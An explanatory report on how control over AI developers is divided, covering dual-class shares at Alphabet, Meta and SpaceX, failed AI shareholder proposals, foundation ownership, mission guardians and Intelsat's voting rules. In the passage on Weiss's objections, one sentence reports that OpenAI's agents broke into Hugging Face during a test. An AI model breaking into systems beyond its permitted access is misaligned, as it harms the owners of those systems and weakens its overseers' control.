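Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft or SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's AI developer xAI in February 2026. All four build AI systems, and none has a body like Anthropic's Trust or the OpenAI Foundation between its shareholders and its board. Public shareholders still cannot outvote the founders at Alphabet, Meta or SpaceX. They could win a vote at Microsoft, but they rejected every AI proposal on the ballot in 2024 and 2025.

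### Who holds the votes

| Company | Votes per share | Largest block | Share of the votes | Share of the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Class A one, Class B ten, Class C none | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the co-founders | 27.4% and 25.3% | about 11% together |
| Meta | Class A one, Class B ten | Mark Zuckerberg | 61% | about 13% |
| Microsoft | One | No controlling holder | – | – |
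| SpaceX | Class A one, Class B ten | Elon Musk | about 82.3% | 42% to 46% |

Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* gives the founders' share of the votes. Shareholders who want equal voting estimated the founders' economic stake in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page on an investor network's website. Zuckerberg's figures come from a similar appeal, PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late version of its prospectus, gives Musk's share of the votes. The share counts in it imply that he owns about 46% of the company, while Fortune (2026) gave 42% shortly before the listing.

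Musk has the most complete control. He is SpaceX's chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman. Class B shares elect a majority of the board, and only a Class B vote can remove him from his posts. Since he holds most of those shares, he can't be removed without his own vote, as Fortune points out. As chief executive, he can order xAI to release a version of its model Grok with fewer safeguards, and no other shareholder can stop him. Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, is in much the same position.

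Page and Brin together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes, but Sundar Pichai runs the company. The two founders sit on its board and are employees paid one dollar a year. The three men form the board's executive committee, which did not meet in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. If Pichai refused to withdraw a product that both founders objected to, they could replace the board, which could then replace him.

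Neither Page nor Brin has a majority of Alphabet's votes alone, so they would have to agree to control the result. If they disagreed and everybody voted, Page would need about 48% of the remaining votes to win and Brin about 52%, so public shareholders would decide. Alphabet lists BlackRock, the fund manager, as the largest outside holder, with 2.5% of the votes. Holders of the company's Class C shares, which make up 45% of the total, would still have no vote.

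This control could last a long time because SpaceX's Class B shares have no expiry date, whereas Anthropic's founders lose their special share some time after most of them have left. The Council of Institutional Investors, a group of pension funds and other investors, wrote to Musk and his board in *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). It asked SpaceX to give every share one vote, or at least to end the unequal votes within a limited period. The council generally recommends seven years.

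### Google's control of DeepMind

A parent company can also control an AI laboratory completely. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders then spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks without agreeing to one. In 2023 Google merged the laboratory with its other main AI group, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

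DeepMind's founders had some leverage because Google had bought the company largely for its researchers, who could have left. But the founders' best chance to secure independence was before the sale, when they could still have refused it. Afterwards they needed the consent of Google, which held all the shares, could replace the directors and paid for the computers. Unlike the fund with 10% of the votes in the earlier example, Google did not have to persuade any other shareholders.

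Google's management can direct DeepMind because Google owns it. A pension fund with Alphabet shares indirectly owns part of DeepMind, but it has no vote on anything DeepMind does.

### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders who cannot elect directors can still propose resolutions, but a founder who holds most of the votes can defeat them. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds 61% of the votes. If he opposes a proposal and 70% of the remaining votes support it, it gets 27.3% of the total. Even if every other shareholder supported it, it would get only 39%.

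Actual results are even lower, because founders vote all their shares and many other shareholders don't vote. In 2026, a proposal to end Meta's unequal voting rights got 26.5% support. The newsletter writer corpgov calculated in *Meta AGM Results* that support was 85.2% excluding Zuckerberg's votes. These figures imply that Zuckerberg cast about 69% of the votes on that proposal, though he holds 61% of the total voting power. With the same turnout, a proposal he opposed would get about 22% support overall if it won 70% of the other votes.

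The table lists the main recent proposals on AI and two human rights proposals about how customers use Microsoft's technology. The Alphabet and Meta votes are from 2026 and the Microsoft votes are from December 2025. SpaceX listed only in June 2026, so it has no comparable record.

| Company | Subject of the proposal | Support | Estimated support without Class B or Zuckerberg's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
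| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Alphabet | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Alphabet | Write AI oversight into the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| Meta | Oversight of AI data usage | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Meta | Data protection and generative AI chatbots | 6.6% | 21.3% |
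| Microsoft | Report on data operations in "human rights hotspots" | 27.5% | – |
| Microsoft | Report on human rights due diligence | 26.3% | – |
| Microsoft | Report on oversight of AI data usage | 13.4% | – |
| Microsoft | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.8% | – |
| Microsoft | Report on the risks of censorship in generative AI | 0.7% | – |

Most of these proposals ask for a report, and none asks a company to withhold or withdraw a model. One reason is that companies may leave proposals about their ordinary business off the ballot, and launching products is ordinary business. In terms of the four degrees of say, shareholders are using their voice to ask for information.

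Even without the founders' votes, none of the AI proposals would have passed. The proposal on Alphabet's training data came closest, with an estimated 37.6% of Class A votes. That estimate is probably too high, because *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes that every Class B share voted against the proposal, and Alphabet's directors and officers hold only 92.2% of those shares. If the other Class B holders had all voted for it, its support among Class A votes would have been about 21%.

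Outside shareholders agree much more about their own rights than about AI. On the same assumption, about 96% of them supported equal voting at Alphabet, and the figure would still be around 80% if the other Class B holders had also voted for it. About 59% declined to approve Alphabet's executive pay. So the founders' votes changed the results on voting rights and pay, but the AI proposals would have clearly failed anyway, and the founders' votes only widened the margin.

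Microsoft's results support the same conclusion. No founder dominates its votes, but a proposal on AI data got only 13.4%, well below the estimated support among outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta. This might be because Microsoft's investors trust their board more. Investors may also vote more freely for a proposal that a founder is certain to defeat, because their votes won't make it pass. Both explanations suggest that giving every Meta share one vote would not turn 33% support into a majority.

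### What the companies did afterwards

The boards of Alphabet and Microsoft opposed all of these proposals, usually because they already had policies on the subject. Alphabet, for example, replied to the misinformation proposal that governance based on its published AI Principles already reduced the risk. The shareholder proposal on AI data at Alphabet received 12.3% of the vote in 2025 and 12.2% after a year of campaigning.

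Alphabet has made one change that resembles what shareholders asked for. In October 2025 it created a board committee for risk and compliance, which it then cited as a reason to reject the proposal on the audit committee's charter. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* counts this as the only proposal that can be said to have influenced the company, but the committee more likely resulted from a lawsuit. Reuters reported in June 2025 that Alphabet had agreed to set up such a committee to settle a case that pension funds holding its shares had brought against its directors over compliance with competition law. The committee was not mainly about AI, and it met once in 2025.

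The two human rights proposals at Microsoft were the ones that most directly concerned a dispute over how a company's technology was used. They followed a summer of protests over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's technology, according to GeekWire, a Seattle news site. In September 2025, after the Guardian reported on mass surveillance of Palestinians, Microsoft stopped providing some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Shareholders voted on 5 December, too late to have caused that decision, but the proposals may have added to the pressure from journalists and staff.

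The more popular of the two proposals received about 1.41 billion votes for and 3.71 billion against (Microsoft, 2025). It would have passed if about 1.15 billion votes had switched sides. Microsoft's board may not want support for the proposal to grow.

In 2024, Microsoft shareholders voted down six proposals, including three on the risks of AI and one on military applications, GeekWire reported in *Microsoft shareholders reject proposals to further study AI's risks to its business*. Microsoft's next annual meeting is on 8 December 2026, according to its *Annual Meeting* page.

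### Harder to propose, harder to sue

American regulators are making it harder for shareholders to use even this limited say. The SEC has stopped reviewing most companies' decisions to leave shareholder proposals off the ballot, and it now wants to abolish the federal rule on such proposals. The number of shareholder proposals at Alphabet fell from 13 in 2025 to ten in 2026, but such a small drop could have many causes, and AI proposals made up a larger share of the ballot.

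The existing rule already favours founders. A company may refuse to put a proposal to another vote if it got less than 5% the first time, and the founders' votes count towards that percentage. A shareholder proposal on AI oversight at Alphabet got 3.7%, so the company can probably keep it off the next ballot. It would have got an estimated 11.5% if only outside shareholders' votes had been counted. At Meta, about 16% of the outside shareholders who vote must support a new proposal that Zuckerberg opposes for it to qualify for another vote a year later.

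If the SEC abolishes its rule, state law and companies' own documents will matter more. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, which lets listed companies set stricter conditions. According to SpaceX, shareholders must have held either $1 million of its voting shares or 3% of them for six months to propose a resolution. A pension fund could easily meet the $1 million threshold, which is about 7,400 shares at the offer price of $135.

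The proposer must also solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk hold less than 18% combined, so even his critics must solicit him, though he doesn't have to agree. Musk is exempt from the notice procedures that other shareholders must follow.

Suing is much harder. A shareholder suing SpaceX's directors on the company's behalf must own 3% of its shares, which would cost about $53 billion at the offer price. Levine, DiNapoli and Frost's *Letter to SpaceX*, from officials responsible for large public pension funds in New York and California, warned that probably only Musk could meet this requirement. At Anthropic, a shareholder with $2 million of shares can sue over how the directors balance competing interests.

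A shareholder who owned 3% of SpaceX would still have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's legal powers, so a careless release of Grok would not be enough. SpaceX also bars class actions and jury trials in these disputes, and sends some of them to private arbitration if a court declines to transfer them to the Texas Business Court. It was the first major company to list with a shareholder arbitration clause after the SEC changed its policy on them in September 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer to implement the SEC's new shareholder arbitration policy* (2026). SpaceX concedes that a court could find parts of these bylaws unenforceable.

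### How a tiny fund won seats at ExxonMobil

Small shareholders sometimes defeat management. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a new investment fund with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, nominated four candidates for the oil company's board. Management campaigned against all four, but shareholders elected three of them.

Engine No. 1's 0.02% stake gave it the right to nominate directors, but it won because it persuaded other shareholders to support its candidates. Large public pension funds in California and New York backed the campaign, and the biggest fund managers, including BlackRock and Vanguard, voted for some of the candidates. ExxonMobil also had one class of shares and no controlling shareholder, and its whole board stood for election every year.

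Those shareholders also had a financial reason to be unhappy. ExxonMobil had lost more than $22 billion in 2020 after years of poor returns. Engine No. 1 argued that the company was spending badly and had no convincing plan for a world that used less oil, and even investors who cared nothing about the climate could agree. The candidates had also worked in the energy industry, so shareholders could not easily dismiss them as campaigners who knew nothing about the business.

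Outside shareholders are quite willing to vote against directors, but at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX they can't remove them, however good their argument. John Elkann won 82.7% of the vote for his seat on Meta's board in 2026. Corpgov estimates that he would have won only 44.6% without Zuckerberg's votes. His poor attendance at meetings may explain the low support. On the same basis, support for John Hennessy, who chairs Alphabet's board, would have fallen from 85% to about 54%.

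Microsoft resembles ExxonMobil much more closely. Each share has one vote, and 12 directors stood for election in 2025. But a campaigner would lack investors who are unhappy with the company's financial results. Microsoft reported over $281 billion in revenue and $128 billion in operating income for that year, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft shareholders invoke Orwell and Copilot as execs tout generational moment*. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, kept his board seat with 93.5% of the vote. An AI accident that caused heavy losses could change investors' attitudes. A campaign to make Microsoft more careful before an accident would have to convince them that caution is profitable.

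Alphabet reports that Vanguard reorganised in January 2026 and that Vanguard's subsidiaries will report their holdings separately. If the subsidiaries also vote separately, campaigners will have to persuade each one to win all of Vanguard's votes.

Winning three of the 12 seats on ExxonMobil's board didn't give Engine No. 1 control of the company's business. Three directors can question management and argue for a change, but the other nine can outvote them. The new directors may have improved how ExxonMobil decided on its investments, but the company stayed in the oil business. In 2024 it completed the purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion.

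### Is it better to sell the shares or to vote them?

An investor who dislikes how a company uses AI can sell the shares in protest, or keep them and vote. *Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares the two using a mathematical model of companies that can reduce the harm they cause to others by giving up some profit. In the model, voting produces the best result for society if most investors care even slightly about other people, while selling does so only if everybody cares a great deal.

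Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could delay a model, which would cost its shareholders $20 billion and save everyone else $60 billion of harm. A woman who owns a millionth of the company, or $1 million of shares, would lose $20,000. Everyone but her, including the other shareholders, would be better off by a total of about $40 billion. If her vote decided the matter, she should vote for the delay if she values a stranger's dollar at more than one two-millionth of her own, as nearly anyone who cares about strangers at all does.

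If she sells instead, somebody else buys her shares. Selling affects the decision only if so many people sell that releasing the model now lowers the company's value by more than the $20 billion, or 2% of its value, that a delay would cost. But as the price falls, investors who don't care about the harm buy the cheaper shares and push the price back up.

The result depends on several assumptions. Shareholders must be able to put the question to a vote, each share must have an equal vote, and the company must follow the vote. Investors must spread their money widely enough that no single company matters much to them. They must also know roughly how large the harm is, which even the developer may not know for a new AI model. This makes the modest proposals for reports easier to understand, because shareholders need information about a danger before they can vote sensibly on it.

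Shares in Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX don't all carry equal votes, as the example assumed. If the company in the example had a founder with 61% of the votes and 13% of the shares, he alone would decide. The delay would cost him $2.6 billion and leave everyone else about $42.6 billion better off, so to favor it he would have to value a stranger's dollar at about six cents or more. That doesn't require exceptional altruism, but it is more than 100,000 times as demanding as the small investor's standard. A founder might meet it and order the delay himself. If he doesn't, the other shareholders can't outvote him, however much they care about other people.

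Microsoft's shares carry equal votes, but the company doesn't have to obey most shareholder resolutions because they are only advisory. To force a change, shareholders would have to replace directors, as they did at ExxonMobil. Fund managers also cast many of the votes on behalf of savers, who may care more or less about AI risks than the managers do.

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales also considered the case where most investors are purely selfish. Selling shares then works better than voting, though neither generally produces the best result. A company is in a similar position if its founder holds a majority of the votes and doesn't care about the harm. Critics can sell their shares to ease their conscience, but this is unlikely to change much. Refusing to buy newly issued shares would put more pressure on the company if it needed the money.

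Buying shares to gain influence makes most sense at Microsoft, and only as part of a campaign that other investors might join. Once a fund has enough shares to nominate a director or propose a resolution, another $10 million of shares adds almost nothing to its share of the vote. It could do more with the money by hiring people who can explain the danger to the managers of the biggest funds. Someone who already owns Microsoft through a pension doesn't need to buy anything and can ask the pension fund how it votes. At SpaceX, $10 million would buy about 74,000 shares, or roughly one vote in 870,000.

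## Does control follow money in other companies?

In most young companies, control follows money up to a point. Investors who put in more money usually get more votes and board seats, but they have to negotiate for these separately from their share of the profits. Founders whom many investors want to back can keep control while raising billions. Economists have studied this bargaining in far more companies than there are AI developers, but they have mostly measured profits, company value and who stays in charge, and rarely what a company lets people do with its products.

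### What venture capitalists ask for

Venture capitalists buy stakes in young companies and hope to sell those stakes later at a large profit. Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) read the contracts behind 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. More than half of the companies worked in software, information technology or telecommunications. Each contract dealt separately with the investors' share of the company's value, their votes, their board seats and what they would receive if the company failed.

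Many contracts also gave the investors more control if the company did badly.

| | If the company meets its targets | If it does badly |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' average share of the company's value | 47% | 56% |
| Deals in which investors have most of the votes | 53% | 69% |
| Deals in which founders have most of the votes | 24% | 12% |
| Deals in which investors have a majority of the board | 25% | 36% |

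In one deal, investors would get voting control if operating profit fell below an agreed amount. In another, investors would get three more board seats if the company's net worth dropped too far, and in a third, they would get a majority of the board if the company failed to hire a chief executive within nine months.

When a company did well, control moved away from its investors. In 95% of the deals, the investors' special shares turned into ordinary ones if the company went public at a high enough price, typically three times what they had paid. They kept their share of the profits but lost their extra rights. Similarly, Anthropic's early investors elected a director of their own only until the company listed.

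Control also grew with the amount invested. Venture capitalists had a majority of the board after only 12% of first funding rounds, compared with 25% of all rounds. Even across all rounds, neither founders nor investors usually had a majority, and directors they had chosen together held the deciding votes.

The sample isn't random, because the researchers already knew the 14 firms and most of those firms may have picked which deals to share. The typical round was also only $4.5 million, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to a developer that raises billions.

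None of the conditions that Kaplan and Stromberg quote limits who may use a product or for what. The closest rewarded employees with shares once the company released a second major version of its product. In other deals, shares depended on the US drug regulator approving a medicine. An investor could similarly withhold part of an AI developer's funding until an outside evaluator passed its next model. This would be practical, since in about 15% of the deals investors held back some of the money until the company met a condition. But there is no sign that these investors wanted a say over safety.

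### Founders whom everybody wants to fund

Experienced founders got better terms even in the 1990s. Investors were about 20% less likely to have voting control of a company if its founder had already taken another one public or sold one to a listed company, though this estimate is statistically weak. They were almost 30% more likely to have voting control if the company had no revenue yet. Kaplan and Stromberg's explanation is that investors want more power to step in when they know less about a founder or a business. A founder with a good record can also turn down a bad offer and wait for another.

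AI founders have since obtained much more control. Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer during the crisis of 2023, later co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. When the company raised $2 billion, she essentially got a veto over board decisions such as accepting a takeover offer, firing executives and approving their pay, according to The Information. Lawyers told the publication that this much control was unprecedented but might be becoming more common. Greg Sands of the venture firm Costanoa Ventures had recently seen a similar arrangement at a start-up that makes AI for defence.

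If five funds each want to provide the whole $2 billion and one of them insists on a board that can dismiss the founder, she can take the money from one of the other four. If that fund were the only one interested, she would have to accept its terms or go without the money. The same $2 billion investment can therefore give an investor more or less control, depending on how many other offers the founder has.

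An investor who asks for a veto over releases therefore risks losing the deal to one who doesn't. Murati's veto, as reported, doesn't cover releases. But a board that needs her consent to fire an executive has little leverage over her if she launches a product too early.

### When founders keep extra votes

Dual-class companies, such as Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, give some shares more votes than others. Gompers, Ishii and Metrick (2010), in *Extreme Governance*, compiled a comprehensive list of such companies in the United States and studied how control affected their value. The list covers 1995 to 2002, according to *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026). Insiders, mostly founders, families and managers, held on average about 60% of the votes but only 40% of the cash-flow rights.

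Insiders' votes and stakes varied across companies, so the researchers could look at votes and stakes separately. They measured value with Tobin's q, roughly a company's market value divided by the value of its assets. Companies tended to be worth more where insiders owned more of them, and less where insiders had more votes. This makes sense if managers sometimes waste money. A founder with 40% of the shares loses 40 cents of every dollar wasted, while one with 10% loses 10 cents, and extra votes protect both from dismissal.

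This correlation could have other causes. For example, founders might keep more votes in businesses that investors would value less anyway. Gompers and colleagues tried to rule this out with facts that predict dual-class shares but shouldn't directly affect value, such as whether a company carries a person's name. In these tests, the link between votes and lower value almost disappeared, while the link between insiders' stakes and higher value mostly remained. Adams and Ferreira doubt that the method works, because a company named after its founder is more likely to have the founder's family in it, which may itself affect its value. The evidence that founders' extra votes reduce a company's value is therefore weak.

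Later research suggests that the effect changes with time. Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, who matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 to similar companies with one class of shares. The dual-class companies were worth more in the first years, especially under younger founders, but less from the seventh year on. The Council of Institutional Investors has asked SpaceX to end its unequal votes, generally after seven years, which fits this result quite well.

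Extra votes don't always keep founders in office. Adams and Ferreira studied 3,290 companies that listed in the United States between 2000 and 2025, when the proportion of new listings that were dual-class, meaning some shares carry more votes than others, rose from about 10% to 35%. Among chief executives who had been replaced since the listing, those at dual-class companies had lasted 3.95 years on average, against 4.66 years elsewhere. Founders were slightly more likely to keep the job at dual-class companies. Among companies still in the data after seven years, 75% of founders who were chief executive when a dual-class company listed still held the post, against 67% at other companies.

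Shares with extra votes can make a company easier to take over. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and the founder owns 10 million that carry ten votes each. A buyer needs only those 10 million shares to get a majority, instead of more than 50 million if all shares had equal votes. If the founder and the buyer disagree by $20 about what a share is worth, they are $200 million apart rather than over $1 billion, so they are more likely to reach a deal. At an AI developer with such shares, a founder who is careful about releases could sell control to somebody who isn't, unless the charter converts the special shares into ordinary ones when they are sold.

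These studies cannot show whether founders with extra votes make better decisions about their products. Spending $1 billion on an unnecessary headquarters could have the same effect on Tobin's q as giving up $1 billion to delay a dangerous product.

### Companies that foundations own

Some companies have a controlling owner that nobody owns. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) call these independent, self-governing owners enterprise foundations. Denmark has about 400 foundations that are economically important because they own companies, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*. Their companies include the shipping group Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. These Danish companies are the largest group of businesses with an owner resembling the OpenAI Foundation.

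Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen and colleagues compared Danish companies with different kinds of owners in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners*. Foundations were very stable owners. Their companies borrowed little, replaced managers less often and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues later added in *Corrigendum* (2019) that nine industrial foundations, the kind of owner they were studying, had helped to pay for the project, though the grants guaranteed the researchers' freedom.

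Patience could help an AI developer whose safety work takes years to produce results. The lower turnover of managers may mean either that foundations choose good managers or that they supervise them weakly. If the OpenAI Foundation behaves like a typical Danish foundation, it will seldom use its power over OpenAI Group's board to change who runs the company.

The closest evidence on how companies behave is a study of 28 countries, which one of its two researchers describes in IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*. Companies owned by foundations scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional companies on environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings combine many measures, so they may not show whether a company ever refused to sell a profitable product. Founders who leave their company to a foundation may also have run it more responsibly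 to begin with, which could explain some of the difference.

A foundation's relationship with a company's managers may matter more than its legal form. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, cites research suggesting that some separation between a foundation's directors and the company's managers helps keep commercial motives from taking over. OpenAI has little such separation because its two boards largely overlap.

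### Ben & Jerry's and the Israeli licence

The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's had independent directors with the power to put its mission before its owner's profits. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter consider this the only precedent for the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic, and they present it as a warning.

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the ice cream maker independent directors who would choose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the ice cream maker's "social mission" and the integrity of its brand. For about two decades, they and Unilever settled their disagreements in private.

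In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's announced, over the objections of its owner, Unilever, that it would not renew the licence of the company that made its ice cream in Israel. They had said that selling there was inconsistent with their mission. The decision was about who could sell a product and where, much like an AI developer's decision to withdraw a model from a country.

The announcement started a fight that lasted for years. Opponents organised counter-boycotts, several American states sold their investments in Unilever, and an activist investor got involved. The directors and Unilever also fought each other in court. Unilever's chief executive resigned, and the company lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's had ever been worth. It is hard to know how much the decision contributed to the resignation and the loss in value, since both can happen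 at a company of Unilever's size for many other reasons.

The directors had wanted to let a licence lapse. According to Fried and Reiter, Unilever acted without their agreement in 2022 and gave the licensee the rights and whatever else it needed to keep selling the ice cream indefinitely in Israel and the territories Israel controls. Unilever spun off its ice-cream businesses in 2025, so the directors' decisions can no longer cost it money.

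The directors had the formal right to overrule Unilever, their owner, on this subject. But Unilever had the money and staff to make a new deal with the licensee anyway, which presumably left the directors with little recourse except a lawsuit.

### Can mission guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter call such directors mission guardians, people with the power to put a company's stated mission before its investors' returns. Critics usually fear that guardians will give in to commercial pressure. Fried and Reiter agree that they may, but argue that guardians can also go too far in pursuing the mission, because they don't answer to the investors or share in the profits. Guardians who go too far may hurt the investors, provoke a reaction and end up damaging the mission too.

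Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in November 2023. The board nearly wiped out the investors by dismissing Altman, then had to take him back, and several researchers known for caring about safety later left to start rival companies. Fried and Reiter think the 2025 restructuring did little to reduce this risk. They expect future companies with guardians to follow Anthropic, which at the time let a large enough majority of stockholders abolish its Trust.

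Their argument rests on very few cases, because they identify only three companies whose guardians can overrule investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Two of the three had a disaster. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of disasters would run from about 9% to 99%. But they are not a random sample, and they differ a great deal. Ben & Jerry's had guardians for about 20 years before the public fight, and some of the private settlements in those years might have been successes.

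The OpenAI case is also less clear than the Ben & Jerry's one. Unilever did the opposite of what Ben & Jerry's directors wanted, but nobody knows how OpenAI would have released its models if the old board had never acted. Fried and Reiter say only that the company may well have become less safe. OpenAI's safety committee has since asked the company to delay two models, apparently without causing a crisis. Delaying a product for a few weeks threatens investors much less than dismissing a popular chief executive without warning.

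If we count Danish foundations as guardians, the sample is larger. They also choose between profits and other goals for companies in which outsiders own shares, and their ownership is unusually stable. However, a foundation that owns a large part of a company loses money when profits fall, unlike the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's. The OpenAI Foundation, with a stake worth close to $200 billion, is more like the Danish foundations in this respect. Its stake gives it equally strong reasons to avoid ruining the company and to approve a profitable release.

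### Guardians without leverage

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, Weiss is more worried that guardians will do too little. He uses "aligned structuring" for arrangements that divide control and profits so that the public interest comes before profit in decisions about developing and deploying AI. OpenAI and Anthropic pioneered this approach by giving much of the control to outsiders without a financial stake and choosing legal forms that allow directors to consider more than profit. Until its restructuring, OpenAI also limited what investors and employees could earn.

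Weiss has two objections to relying on outsiders. The first is that they may have formal control but lack the money, computing power or expertise the company needs, and whoever provides these can pressure them. Even guardians who care only about the public may give in rather than let the company fail. The second is that outsiders may make worse decisions than insiders, who know more about the technology. This objection has some force at Anthropic, where most trustees come from other fields, but insiders make mistakes too. OpenAI's staff, for example, advised against stopping the test from which its agents later broke into Hugging Face.

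He also doubts that limits on profits change how investors behave. OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft, had agreed to limits of up to 100 times what they put in. At the highest limit, Microsoft's $13 billion could have grown to $1.3 trillion, well above OpenAI's value of $852 billion in May 2026. A technology company can also profit in ways these limits don't cover, such as selling cloud services to the developer or putting the developer's models into office software.

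Weiss thinks a lower limit might even make investors less careful about safety. Suppose a developer can earn $10 billion by releasing a model now, or delay it and earn $15 billion over the following years because customers trust it more. An investor who would reach the limit at $10 billion gains nothing from waiting. This argument depends on safety being profitable in the end. If the delay only loses money, investors who have already reached their limit have less reason to oppose it.

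Weiss thinks special legal forms add little, because courts already let directors of ordinary companies consider safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term profits. He also fears that unusual structures deter investors and staff. Anthropic nevertheless sold about $81 billion of shares in its offering while the Trust could elect most of its board. A less successful start-up with an unusual structure might find it harder to raise money.

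### Staff and suppliers who own shares

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic protected themselves against the wrong people. Its title comes from Hart and Zingales's theory of how listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a careful company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to drop its safeguards offers $110. A shareholder with 1,000 of its many millions of shares gains $10,000 by accepting, and her decision almost certainly won't determine whether the bid succeeds, so she may accept even if she would rather keep the safeguards. The company's directors know this, so they drop the safeguards themselves to raise the share price and keep the bidder away.

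When the chapter appeared in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were private companies, without thousands of small shareholders who might sell to a bidder. Both had taken power away from investors but had also given large stakes to employees and to suppliers such as Microsoft. The chapter calls these employees and suppliers "superstakeholders". They want profit as much as ordinary shareholders do, and they can also withhold work or computing power that the developer cannot easily replace.

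Shares also change how much risk employees will accept. An engineer who lives on a salary has reasons to avoid risks, since she could lose her job if the company fails. If she also has shares worth $1 million and the company's value nearly triples within a year, as OpenAI's did before a share sale in early 2024, she gains more than $1.5 million. She may then accept a riskier strategy, especially if a competitor would hire her quickly.

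The chapter's main evidence is the 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI, and it describes its account of the motives as speculation. The pauses of 2026 count somewhat against the argument, because OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training while employees and suppliers still owned large stakes. But these pauses were short and followed serious incidents, so they don't show whether the same people would accept a year-long delay that cost them half their wealth.

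The chapter suggests paying employees extra shares if the developer meets safety goals and fewer if accidents happen. Someone would have to measure safety, and a board that had become more interested in profit could set easy goals. The chapter favors an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Trust. Such awards also usually depend on results over three years, while some harms may appear much later.

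The developer could also borrow money to pay staff and suppliers in cash. The chapter discusses low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, reducing everybody else's percentage of the company. If a fund lent the developer $1 billion at 3% when it would otherwise pay 9%, the developer would save $60 million a year. That is small compared with the billions it could save by dropping an expensive safety commitment, so the fund would need to lend far more or receive a very large number of shares. The contract would also have to define what counts as abandoning the mission, or name somebody to decide.

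Few investors are likely to lend the sums that leading developers need at a lower return in exchange for safety commitments. OpenAI said it was moving towards a more conventional company because donations and limited profits could not pay for its work, and Anthropic has since committed to spend about $895 billion. A start-up that needs $50 million could more realistically find such a lender.

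## Did paying for satellites, enriched uranium and vaccines bring control over them?

Unlike the venture capitalists in Kaplan and Stromberg's study, governments that pay for a new technology often want to limit how people use it, because they care about who gets it as well as what it earns. Communications satellites, enriched uranium and Covid-19 vaccines were all expensive and strategically important, and those who paid for them usually had some written rights. Later disputes tested how much control those rights gave them.

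### Intelsat's first voting rules

In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite communications system alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, explains why the United States brought in other countries. The US wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it didn't want the telephone company AT&T to build a network that served only rich countries. It also needed other governments to share out radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory.

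In August 1964 the United States signed an interim treaty with allied countries. Each member paid a fixed percentage of the cost, called its quota. It owned the same percentage of the satellites and had the same percentage of the votes on the governing committee. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) reproduces the quotas. The treaty put the initial cost at $200 million.

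| Member | Votes | Share of the first $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | $122.0 million |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% | $16.8 million |
| France | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| West Germany | 6.1% | $12.2 million |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9% | $19.8 million |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | $17.0 million |

A simple majority decided ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone as long as members with another 8.5% of the votes attended. Fourteen listed matters required the largest member's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points. These included the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts, launches, the price of using the system and technical standards for ground stations.

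A listed decision therefore needed 73.5% of the votes. The other members had only 39% between them, so nothing on the list could pass without the United States. They had to withhold more than 26.5% to block an American proposal. Britain, France and West Germany together had 20.6%, so even the three largest European members needed votes from smaller ones.

The treaty also made it hard for Europe to hold out. If the committee went 60 days without agreeing on the satellite type, a budget item, a contract or a launch, the extra votes required fell from 12.5 points to 8.5, the combined share of Canada, Australia and Japan. The United States had insisted on including those three as a counterweight to the Europeans.

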